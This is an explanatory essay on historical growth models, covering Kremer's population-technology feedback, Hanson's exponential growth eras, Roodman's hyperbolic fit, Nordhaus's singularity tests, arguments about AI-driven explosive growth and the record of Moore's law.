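2. Whenever people have more than they need to live on, they raise more children, until output per person falls back to a fixed level. Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798. It makes p proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is one half, for example, doubling the level of technology supports four times as many people.
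3. Each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore g × p, where g is a constant.

By the second step, the growth rate of population is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. Substituting the third step gives

dp/dt = (g/(1 − α)) × p².

In von Foerster's fit and Finney's example on the Extropians list, population growth is proportional to the square of population. Kremer derives this relationship by assuming that income per person and each person's contribution to the growth rate of technology stay constant.

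The second of these looks doubtful, because research tends to get harder, but the model can still produce an infinite population when it does. Suppose each person's contribution is proportional to 1/Aᵇ. With α at one half, p grows as A², so the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(2 − b), and population becomes infinite in finite time for any b below 2. If b is 1, for example, each doubling of technology halves what one person contributes but supports four times as many people, so the growth rate doubles.

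### Five regions that the sea separated

A good fit to world population can't establish this mechanism, since many other things grew over the same centuries. Kremer therefore looked for populations that had been isolated from one another. At the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If all five regions began with similar technology, they also began with similar population densities. The larger regions then had more inventors, so they should have advanced faster and become more densely populated.

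The last column of the table gives numerical values for this prediction, assuming that every region had the same density in 10,000 BC and that a simple hyperbola ending in 2027 describes the Old World.

| Region | Land, in millions of km² | People per km² in about 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.9 | 4.9 (assumed) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
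| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0.21 |

The order is roughly what Kremer expected. By 1500 the Old World had iron and ocean-going ships, and the Americas had farming and cities. Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who had simpler tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the world population curve is, because the prediction concerns differences between places and doesn't depend on when the curve reaches infinity.

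The sizes of the gaps are less convincing. The close match for the Americas depends on Kremer's figure of 14 million inhabitants. Some later estimates are nearer 60 million, which would give about 1.6 people per square kilometre. Australia was far emptier than the equation predicts, probably because so much of it is desert. Under the equation, a small population can stagnate but not disappear, so the extinction of Flinders Island's population needs a further explanation, such as the loss of skills in a very small group.

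Five regions are also too few to separate the effect of population from the other effects of land area. A large continent has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and the Old World had most of the useful large animals. The test supports Kremer's claim that larger populations cause faster technological progress, but it can't show that growth is proportional to the square of population rather than some other power.

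### How well the hyperbola fitted the distant past

Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people in the year 1, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 330 million. For the year 1000 it gives 187 million, compared with estimates of roughly 250 to 350 million. Population therefore doubles over that millennium under the formula, while some estimates show hardly any growth.

*Global population* re-examines the data from the end of the last ice age to 2023 and finds that the pattern of growth changed several times, including at the fall of the Roman Empire, so growth did not accelerate steadily. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) divides the years since 10,000 BC into four stages, each with its own equation. It confirms von Foerster's hyperbola, but only for part of that period. *Hominid evolution*, by contrast, finds that one hyperbola is a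 fairly good approximation from the Palaeolithic to modern times.

People disagree about how well a hyperbola fits the population data partly because they apply different standards. The fit looks good on a chart that runs from a few million people to several billion, where an error of a factor of two or three is barely visible. It looks much worse when the test is whether growth sped up from one century to the next.

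*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also reports that later fits gave exponents between 0.7 and 1, compared with von Foerster's 0.99. All of these produce an infinite value, so the choice of exponent matters little to the main conclusion. The paper finds that the doomsday equation describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution better than competing models.

The early population estimates are weak. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that widely used figures for the distant past, including those in the atlas that supplied much of Kremer's data, often rest on little evidence. For prehistory, researchers usually multiply the area of habitable land by a density that seems plausible for people with a given technology. In doing so, they assume the link between technology and population that Kremer wanted to test.

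The case for faster-than-exponential population growth is strongest for the few centuries before 1960, when the growth rate clearly rose and the figures are better. The apparent regularity over two thousand years adds less support than von Foerster's chart suggests. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits an even steeper hyperbola to world output up to 1973.

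### How falling birth rates ended the trend

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The last link broke when parents who became richer had fewer children and spent more on each of them. Wars, poverty and disease had not stopped world population growth, and *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* attributes the slowdown to the spread of this decline in fertility.

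In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, because of better food, sanitation and medicine, and population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows. Researchers still argue about why birth rates fall. They point to higher incomes, schooling for girls, the survival of more children, contraception and family planning campaigns. Income can't be the whole explanation, since families in Bangladesh became much smaller while the country was still poor.

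Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn’t allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, in which von Foerster and colleagues called for people to have fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, the cut they had called for. Women now have 2.3 children on average, according to IISD, close to the paper's "just a little above two". China and India used coercion at times, but much of the change came from families' own decisions, without a worldwide control mechanism. The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children.

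The fitted curve did not show this because it was based only on population totals. Growth is births minus deaths, and it was rising in the 1950s because deaths were falling. The world then had about 37 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, growth could not have exceeded 3.7% without a higher birth rate. The growth rate given by the formula passes that level in 2000. For the population to stay on the curve, people would have had to have more and more children, and there was no sign in the data that they would.

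French birth rates had already been falling since around 1800, and those in much of western Europe were low by the 1930s, but falling death rates elsewhere hid the decline in the world total. By 1975, the world growth rate had been below its peak for more than a decade. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) recounts that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner still estimated that year that population would reach infinity 54 years after 1972, which again gave 2026.

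Kremer's model helps explain why the trend could not have continued. Its second step assumes that population grows fast enough to keep better technology from raising income per person. As technology improves faster, people eventually cannot raise enough children to keep up, and income per person rises. Kremer allowed for population growth to slow once incomes were high enough. The acceleration therefore helped bring about its own end, although no one could have predicted when from population totals alone.

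In the feedback loops that Solomonoff and Moravec described, computers do the inventing, so a fall in birth rates would not stop the loops. Smaller families prevented the infinite population in von Foerster's forecast. To prevent Solomonoff's infinity in a similar way, the people funding artificial researchers would have to keep cutting the budget about as fast as computing became cheaper.

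## Robin Hanson's eras of steady growth and the world economy

World population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but the world economy kept doubling every fifteen to twenty years. In 1998, Robin Hanson, who had pressed both Vinge and Yudkowsky for a clearer argument, built a model of investment in which human patience stays constant. That year he also described the history of the world economy as a few long eras, each with a constant doubling time.

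### What savers want and what technology offers

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled every two years for half a century. Consumption per person had taken about 35 years to double.

Economists call anything that helps to make products "capital", including machines, skills and designs. People can use capital to make things to consume or to make more capital. Technology determines which investment projects are possible and how well they pay. Savings fund the best projects first, so each extra dollar goes to a slightly worse one. Human nature determines how much people are willing to save, because they want a reward for waiting. The market return settles at the return on the worst funded project, which is just enough to attract the last saver.

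Hanson wrote the savers' side as r = p + ag, where r is the yearly return savers demand, p is the rate at which they discount the future, a is their aversion to risk, and g is the growth of consumption per person. He set a at 1 and p at 3% a year, and argued that evolution had fixed both. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value a benefit to a child one generation later half as much as a benefit to themselves today, a discount rate of about 3% a year. If consumption per person grows at 2% a year, savers demand a yearly return of 5%.

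These preferences give the economy two modes. While good projects are scarce, better technology mostly leads people to save more and hardly changes the return. Once people save nearly as much as they usefully can, further improvements raise returns and growth instead, and only this faster mode resembles a singularity.

### Races and bottlenecks

A few spectacular inventions would not push the economy into the fast mode. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many very profitable investments, but rivals had earlier spent heavily racing for that position. Hanson argued that such races use up most of the extra profit, because investors start each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile. Growth depends on the return from the worst project that still gets funded, and a technology has to help almost everywhere to raise that return.

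Bottlenecks make this difficult. Most production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, specialized workers, distribution and regulatory approval. Hanson's example was electricity, where most of the price pays for delivery. If generation makes up a third of the bill, even free generation would cut the bill by only a third. Similarly, the price of computers was falling very fast in 1998, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the business that used them was not.

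The strength of the argument depends on how an input's share of spending changes as it gets cheaper. Suppose computing makes up 5% of costs and improves by 40% a year. If it keeps its 5% share, it adds about two percentage points to annual economic growth. If the share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, the contribution fades towards zero, and if the share rises, growth accelerates. Hanson assumed that lagging inputs would come to dominate costs, which was reasonable for computers that needed trained people beside them but is less obvious for machines that could replace those people.

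His model does allow explosive growth under certain conditions. The worst project that gets funded must return far more than 3%. Investments must benefit outsiders as well as investors, and the savings rate must be close to the share of the benefits that investors keep. Population must grow more slowly than about 3% a year. Hanson knew of no technology that met the first condition, but thought all new technologies together might eventually meet it.

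### How a savings trend gives a date near 2150

To estimate the timing, Hanson calculated a "savings fraction", which is the savings rate divided by the share of a project's benefits that the investor keeps. In his model, this fraction equals total economic growth divided by the return that savers demand.

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Return | Savings fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
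| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

Since 1825 the fraction had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 100% near 2150. With population growth at its 1995 rate, the equations give economic growth of 3.4% a year at a fraction of 68%, 6.4% at 80%, 14% at 90% and 30% at 95%, with growth becoming infinite at 100%.

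The steady rise is therefore a hyperbola in another form. In the last decades before 2150, the yearly growth rate is roughly eight divided by the number of years left, whereas in von Foerster's formula it is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The trend is also not independent evidence of acceleration, because Hanson calculated the fraction from the growth rates instead of measuring savings.

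Faster population growth also contributed to the rise, but population growth has since slowed. If consumption per person still grows by 2% a year, the 2026 population growth rate of 0.83% gives a fraction of 57%, well below the 1995 figure. With no population growth, the fraction would be 40%. The date of 2150 has therefore lost most of its support, although the conditions for explosive growth don't depend on that date.

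### Hunting, farming and industry

On 5 June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson told the Extropians list that the history of the world economy looked like a sequence of eras of exponential growth. He thought a faster era might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. He wrote the idea up in September and revised it in May 2000 as *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

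Hanson started from the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC. Until the last few centuries, most people lived near subsistence, so the early figures are essentially guesses about population.

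| Era | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the era before | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250-fold | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold | More than 590-fold |

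Hanson pictured each new era as a small, fast-growing economy inside the old one. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else barely grows, catches up with the rest in about 150 years. That is a long time for the people living through it, but short compared with an era that lasts thousands of years.

Hanson's equations also allow the old and new economies to affect each other. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so the fit gives a sharp transition. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the next transition gradual. As a result, the industrial era only begins to dominate in 2020, and the actual economy of 2000 was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3. In a simpler version that adds the eras together, he needed an extra era with a 58-year doubling time to smooth the path into an industrial era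 that doubles every 15 years.

If the next jump resembles one of those in the table, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would grow to about seven million times its size in one year. The date of the jump is much less certain. The next era should have started in 1976 if the industrial era brings only as much growth as farming did, or in 1996 if it brings as much as hunting did. A different way of counting growth gave 2067 and 2075, and comparisons with the era of brain growth gave 2072 and 2120. Hanson concluded that the change would probably come within the next century, if faster growth is possible.

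### What two or three transitions can support

The three forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks look precise because the three jumps in growth rate happen to be similar. Only two of these are jumps in world product, because the other involves growth in brain size, which Hanson acknowledged is not economic growth. If jumps vary at random, with their logarithms following a bell curve, a standard 90% range for the next doubling time based on two jumps runs from less than a day to about six months. Including the brain-size jump narrows the range to between five days and a month.

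The sizes of the jumps in growth rate depend on uncertain data. In March 2000, Finney quoted an earlier version of the fit, which used older estimates of prehistoric population. That version divided the time before farming into one era in which the economy doubled every 1.4 million years and another in which it doubled every 130,000 years, a jump of only about tenfold. If the next jump, from the industrial era, were also tenfold, the economy would double about every seven months. Finney also wondered whether estimates of world product over millennia are meaningful, since the quality of products is so subjective.

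Hanson checked the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he preferred predicted 22-fold. For the years since his paper, his preferred fit implies growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% in 2020. At those rates the economy would have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The simple sum was closer, at about 2.4-fold, but also too high.

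Hanson proposed another test in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If hunting was a single era, human abilities should have grown smoothly, without the burst of creativity that many archaeologists placed about 50,000 years ago. Newer finds supported him, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but continuous acceleration would also explain them. A reader objected that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because most people would be dead before anyone could check it.

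Hanson knew that the trend's main weakness was the lack of a theory to explain it. On 27 September 1998 he called the trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, and said that a model of the next change would add a lot more confidence. His best attempt at a theory was that growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow. Artificial workers would remove this limit, and growth would then depend on how fast computers improve. A model he built on this idea raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. That is about 34 times slower than the trend's most spectacular figure, a doubling every 2.3 weeks, so his theory supports a new era but not one that fast.

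### One smooth curve

The same history can also be read as continuous acceleration, with farming and industry as bumps on a single curve. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the modern era's much faster growth fits either reading, and that only the reading with separate eras raises the question of another jump. Hanson's eras fitted his data with an average error of 1.7%, while a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2004 had an error of 10%. But we should expect the eras to fit more closely, because they have about eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only two or three.

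David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the most careful case for the single curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains why economic theory leads to acceleration so easily. His example is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. In one generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy.

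Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he made the growth rate proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so it rises by about 46% whenever the economy doubles. He also added random shocks, so each run of the model gives a different history, some with something like an earlier industrial revolution. The model gave a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output would never become infinite, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years.

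The date is much less certain than that margin suggests. With data only up to 2000, Roodman got 2031, so adding 19 years of data made the date 16 years later. The curve implies growth of roughly 6.5% a year around 2019, but the economy had averaged 3.7% since 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the date also depends on the period used. Growth between 500 and 1000 points to about 2100, while growth between 1300 and 1950 points to the late twentieth century.

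Roodman also tested whether earlier data could have predicted later growth. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high too. Since 1960, growth has been slower and steadier than the curve predicts. Hanson's model describes a burst of acceleration followed by a steady rate, so this test favours eras over a single curve, though it doesn't show that another era is coming.

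A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggested a compromise of adding at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's date, because slow periods tend to last for a few doublings of the economy and his equation ignores this. Roodman took the infinite output in his result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could also collapse, not as something he expected to happen. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model produced a crash instead of an explosion.

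### A century and a half of steady growth

The pattern is different in rich countries. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. If poorer countries catch up and then slow down, and population growth also falls, world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, the world economy would be about six times as large in 2100 as in 2026.

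This forecast has the best recent record of the three, but little theory behind it. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed. Roodman knows of no simple explanation for this steadiness, so he can't rule out that it is a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for most of history but has not accelerated in the leading economies since about 1880. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing number of people looking for them. More output used to mean more people, as in Kremer's model, so growth accelerated. That link ended when richer families had fewer children. This explanation is more convincing than extending either trend, because it identifies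 what changed. It implies that growth will slow if the number of researchers stops growing, and could accelerate again if machines also do research.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were already having this effect. He concentrated on how easily firms can replace labour and other ordinary inputs with "information capital" such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and the inputs that grow slowly hold growth back, as in Hanson's bottlenecks.

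In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by a constant 10% a year, the labour force stays the same size, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth is unremarkable for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. A constant rate of progress in one input can thus make the whole economy accelerate. Wage growth also rises, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

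Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour with an elasticity above one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed | About 2100 |
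| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Failed | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed | More than a century away |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Failed | – |

In the final version of Nordhaus's paper, published in 2021, two tests passed, three failed and one was ambiguous. The 2015 draft had a similar result, with two of seven indicators met, according to Futurism. The most direct failure was productivity. The part of output growth that added labour and capital cannot explain peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014.

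The projected dates are weaker evidence than the failures. Nordhaus estimated when capital's share would reach 80% by assuming it would keep rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year. In his simulation, however, the share rises faster as growth accelerates, so assuming a constant rate probably gives too late a date. The data also end before current AI systems existed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated the tests. It keeps three of them and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could push that ratio either way, which casts doubt on one of the three tests that failed in Nordhaus's study. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" on 1 July 2026, when two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence,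 and six were neutral.

The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Nordhaus found much the same two signs in 2017. Both continue trends that started long before recent AI. The lab compares current values with the level in 2010, so it counts a continuing trend as evidence, and "strong" need not mean that anything has sped up. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to rise in any singularity, was rated neutral.

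### The case for and against explosive growth from AI

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. He mainly argues that AI could restore the feedback that ended when birth rates fell. More output would pay for more machines, which would do the work and research that only people can do now, and so produce still more output. He also argues that because growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, we should give some probability to its happening again. This is a reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but we can't use it to estimate how likely such growth is.

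Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers who study trends in AI, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and doubts about how fast automation would spread.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". If machines do all the work, output is AKᵅ, where K is the quantity of machines and A is the level of technology. Diminishing returns eventually stop the explosion if α is slightly below 1, but output becomes infinite if α is slightly above 1. On this view, the explosion follows trivially from removing labour from the equation.

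The objection holds in the very long run but matters less over the range under debate. If α is 0.95 and people reinvest a constant share of output, the growth rate of the stock of machines, before subtracting wear and tear, falls by only 29% while the stock grows a thousandfold. An economy that grew a thousandfold before slowing down would still have exploded.

A better objection is that full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, and a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year. If α is 1, the economy grows by a quarter of 33%, minus 5%, or about 3.3% a year. Growth of 30% requires a dollar of machines to produce $1.40 a year. A $10,000 robot that did $50,000 worth of work a year would easily exceed that, but its owner would also need buildings, energy and materials, whose supply may grow slowly. The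 disagreement therefore still depends on Hanson's bottlenecks.

A bottleneck doesn't necessarily prevent explosive growth. Roodman included a fixed supply of natural resources in one simulation, so that doubling everything except resources and technology less than doubled output. Technology still improved fast enough for output to explode. But he gave resources an exponent of only 0.1, and a scarcer or less replaceable input would hold growth back more. Nobody has measured how well AI could replace such inputs in an economy where AI did most of the work.

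### Growth and productivity in 2026

The latest American figures show faster productivity growth, but nothing close to explosive growth. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated in Fortune (2026) that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thought companies were beginning to benefit from years of investment in AI, but wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. His lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity as of July 2026.

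The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. Nearly all the growth therefore came from higher output per worker. AI could be the cause, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives another explanation. Companies often keep more staff than they need through a downturn, and productivity rises when they later cut the extra hours, even without new technology. Annual labour growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. Capital growth also fell, which makes it less likely that companies were replacing workers with machines across the economy.

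Investors seem to expect faster growth. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes a paper that infers expected growth from spending on data centres. The five largest builders spent about $380 billion in 2025, and the paper estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. If these firms are investing sensibly, the paper's model implies that average growth will rise from 2% to 7% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, although the economy would still take about ten years to double. The estimate reflects the firms' expectations, which may be wrong.

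Ordinary growth in 2026 is evidence against Roodman's curve, which requires almost 9% a year by now. It is much weaker evidence against Hanson's eras, in which growth stays steady until shortly before a jump. In the transition Hanson sketched for the 2040s, the new era raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. A growth rate of 4% would become about 4.02% and then 4.24%, and nobody would notice so small a change in the statistics. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

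## Moore's law from 1965 to 2026

Vinge, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Kurzweil based their predicted dates on the growth of computer hardware, which they usually called Moore's law. The law began as a forecast about the cheapest way to make a chip. By the 1990s people used the name for transistor counts, processor speed and the price of computing, which changed at different rates and slowed at different times.

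### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore published his forecast in the magazine *Electronics* in April 1965, when he ran the research laboratory of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Tuomi retraces his argument in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Making a chip had a fixed cost, so each component cost more on a chip with few of them, but chips with too many were often defective. The cost per component was lowest at a number in between. That number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

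Moore's forecast for 1975 assumes that the number of components doubles every year for ten years. He considered the long-run rate less certain than the short-run one, but saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least that long. His cost figures only weakly support yearly doubling. They show a rise from 10 to 50 components in three years, which is a doubling every 15 or 16 months. At that rate, the number would have reached about 11,000 in 1975.

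In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the forecast and split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components had raised their density 32-fold. He attributed the remaining 100-fold increase to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better layouts, and thought engineers had nearly exhausted it. The other two factors alone give about nine doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore now expected "a doubling every two years, rather than every year".

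Tuomi found Moore's review confusing. Its newest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits, but Moore's calculation required about 64,000 components. Moore had also switched from describing the chip with the cheapest components to describing the most complex chip anyone could make. In 1979 Moore published a chart on which most of Intel's chips had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the curve indicated.

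### Where the 18 months came from

In the 1990s, futurists usually quoted Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. Moore later complained, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He recalled that a colleague at Intel got the figure by combining the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds. Tuomi doubted this explanation because the figure was already common in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly.

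Doubling every 18 months and doubling every two years give very different results over a few decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months from there gives about 1.5 billion by 2000, while doubling every two years gives 52 million. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million.

Tuomi looked for a steady doubling time in several kinds of data. The table converts the yearly price changes he reports into halving times.

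| Quantity | Period | Time to double, or for prices to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | First decade, from 1971 | 22 months |
| | 80386 and 80486 chips | 33 months |
| | Pentium to Pentium II | 54 months |
| Instructions per second on Intel processors | 1971 to early 1990s | A little over 3 years |
| Price of memory chips | 1974–1979 | 16 months |
| | 1980–1985 | 18 months |
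| | 1986–1996 | 39 months |
| Price of desktop computers, adjusted for quality | 1976–1989 | 42 months |
| | 1989–1994 | 20 months |
| | 1994–1999 | 16 months |

Desktop computer prices fell at an increasing rate, while memory chip prices fell at a decreasing rate. Progress also depended on customers. Intel's speed ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. During that period, chip makers built factories for a boom in demand, but customers then bought only about a third of what they had predicted. The pause was a small version of the stall Vinge imagined in 2007.

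Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid" and had survived because people chose the definition and data to suit it. The semiconductor industry's official roadmap for 2001, for instance, defined the law as an 18-month doubling but used a three-year doubling in its own processor forecasts. Mollick (2006) also found that the law's record did not justify the praise it received. He noted that companies base production goals on the law, which makes it look more reliable as a measure of progress.

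### What survives of the two-year doubling

Tuomi's data rule out a constant doubling time from one decade to the next, but his conclusion goes too far for transistor counts. Growth from 2,250 to 42 million transistors in 29 years is a doubling every 24 or 25 months. The counts Thorstad quotes for 1972 and 2022 give 25 doublings in 50 years. The 2022 chip is two pieces of silicon joined together, but counting only one of them removes one doubling. Moore's 1975 forecast has therefore held on average for half a century, with deviations that lasted for years.

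Tuomi also made computing prices look steadier than they were. He wrote that prices falling by 20% to 30% a year halve every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for something that grows by 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23 months. Both times are still longer than 18 months.

In a second paper in 2003, Tuomi disputed Kurzweil's chart of computing over the twentieth century. Kurzweil replied that year that his law concerned the computing power a dollar buys and did not depend on how many transistors fit on a chip. His reply answers the objection about Intel's processors but not the one about prices. Kurzweil needed evidence that the doubling time had shrunk to about a year by 2000. Desktop prices are some evidence of this, but economists disagreed about how to adjust them for quality. For the late 1990s,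 one method gave a fall of 41% a year and another gave 17%, or halving times of 16 and 45 months.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. In personal computers, clock speed roughly quadrupled in the first decade of Tuomi's data, rose almost tenfold from 1986 to 1995, and then rose faster still. In 2004 Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles a second. Intel cancelled a planned 4-billion-cycle version that year and turned to putting several processors on one chip. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 billion cycles a second in short bursts, an increase of about 60% in two decades.

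Heat stopped clock speeds from rising. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch the transistor), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. Shrinking every dimension by 30% cuts the capacitance by 30%. If engineers also cut the voltage by 30% and raise the clock speed by 40%, each transistor uses about half the power in half the area, so the chip gets no hotter. By the mid-2000s, they could hardly lower the voltage further because the transistors would leak too much current. Without the lower voltage, each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, so every square millimetre produces about twice the heat.

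The Extropians had been watching for a different obstacle. In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, Finney (2002) passed on a report that the standard way of making chips would reach its limits in about a decade and had no clear successor. In October 2004, someone on a later version of their mailing list asked whether Moore's law was slowing down, and Christian Weisgerber replied with the abstract of Tuomi's paper.

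Transistors kept shrinking past Finney's date. The smallest features measured 0.13 microns (130 nanometres) in 2002, and had to shrink by a factor of about 1.4 for each doubling of transistor density. At one doubling every two years, they would measure about 2 nanometres in 2026. Manufacturers sell "2-nanometre" chips, but these names stopped describing the size of any part of the transistor long ago, so the match is weak evidence of how small transistors have become.

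The change affects Yudkowsky's argument, in which every doubling of computer power makes the designers think twice as fast. Since the mid-2000s, a doubling has mostly meant more calculations at the same time, which Sandberg had considered possible in 1998. This speeds up a mind only if its work can be divided into parts that run simultaneously. The work of neural networks divides well, which is why graphics chips with thousands of small processors became the standard hardware for AI. Doubling the number of processors barely speeds up work that must be done one step at a time.

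Computing per dollar kept improving, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared several estimates. In one series for ordinary processors, performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years. The doubling time was about the same for graphics chips calculating with 16-bit numbers, and almost three years for the top graphics chips. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and less than a year by 2016.

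### The research behind each doubling

A constant doubling time may depend on a growing amount of research. In 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians list for figures on this. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published such figures in a working paper in 2017 and in final form in 2020.

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Many of these firms also did other research, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of their research spending went to semiconductors. They divided this spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This "effective" number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

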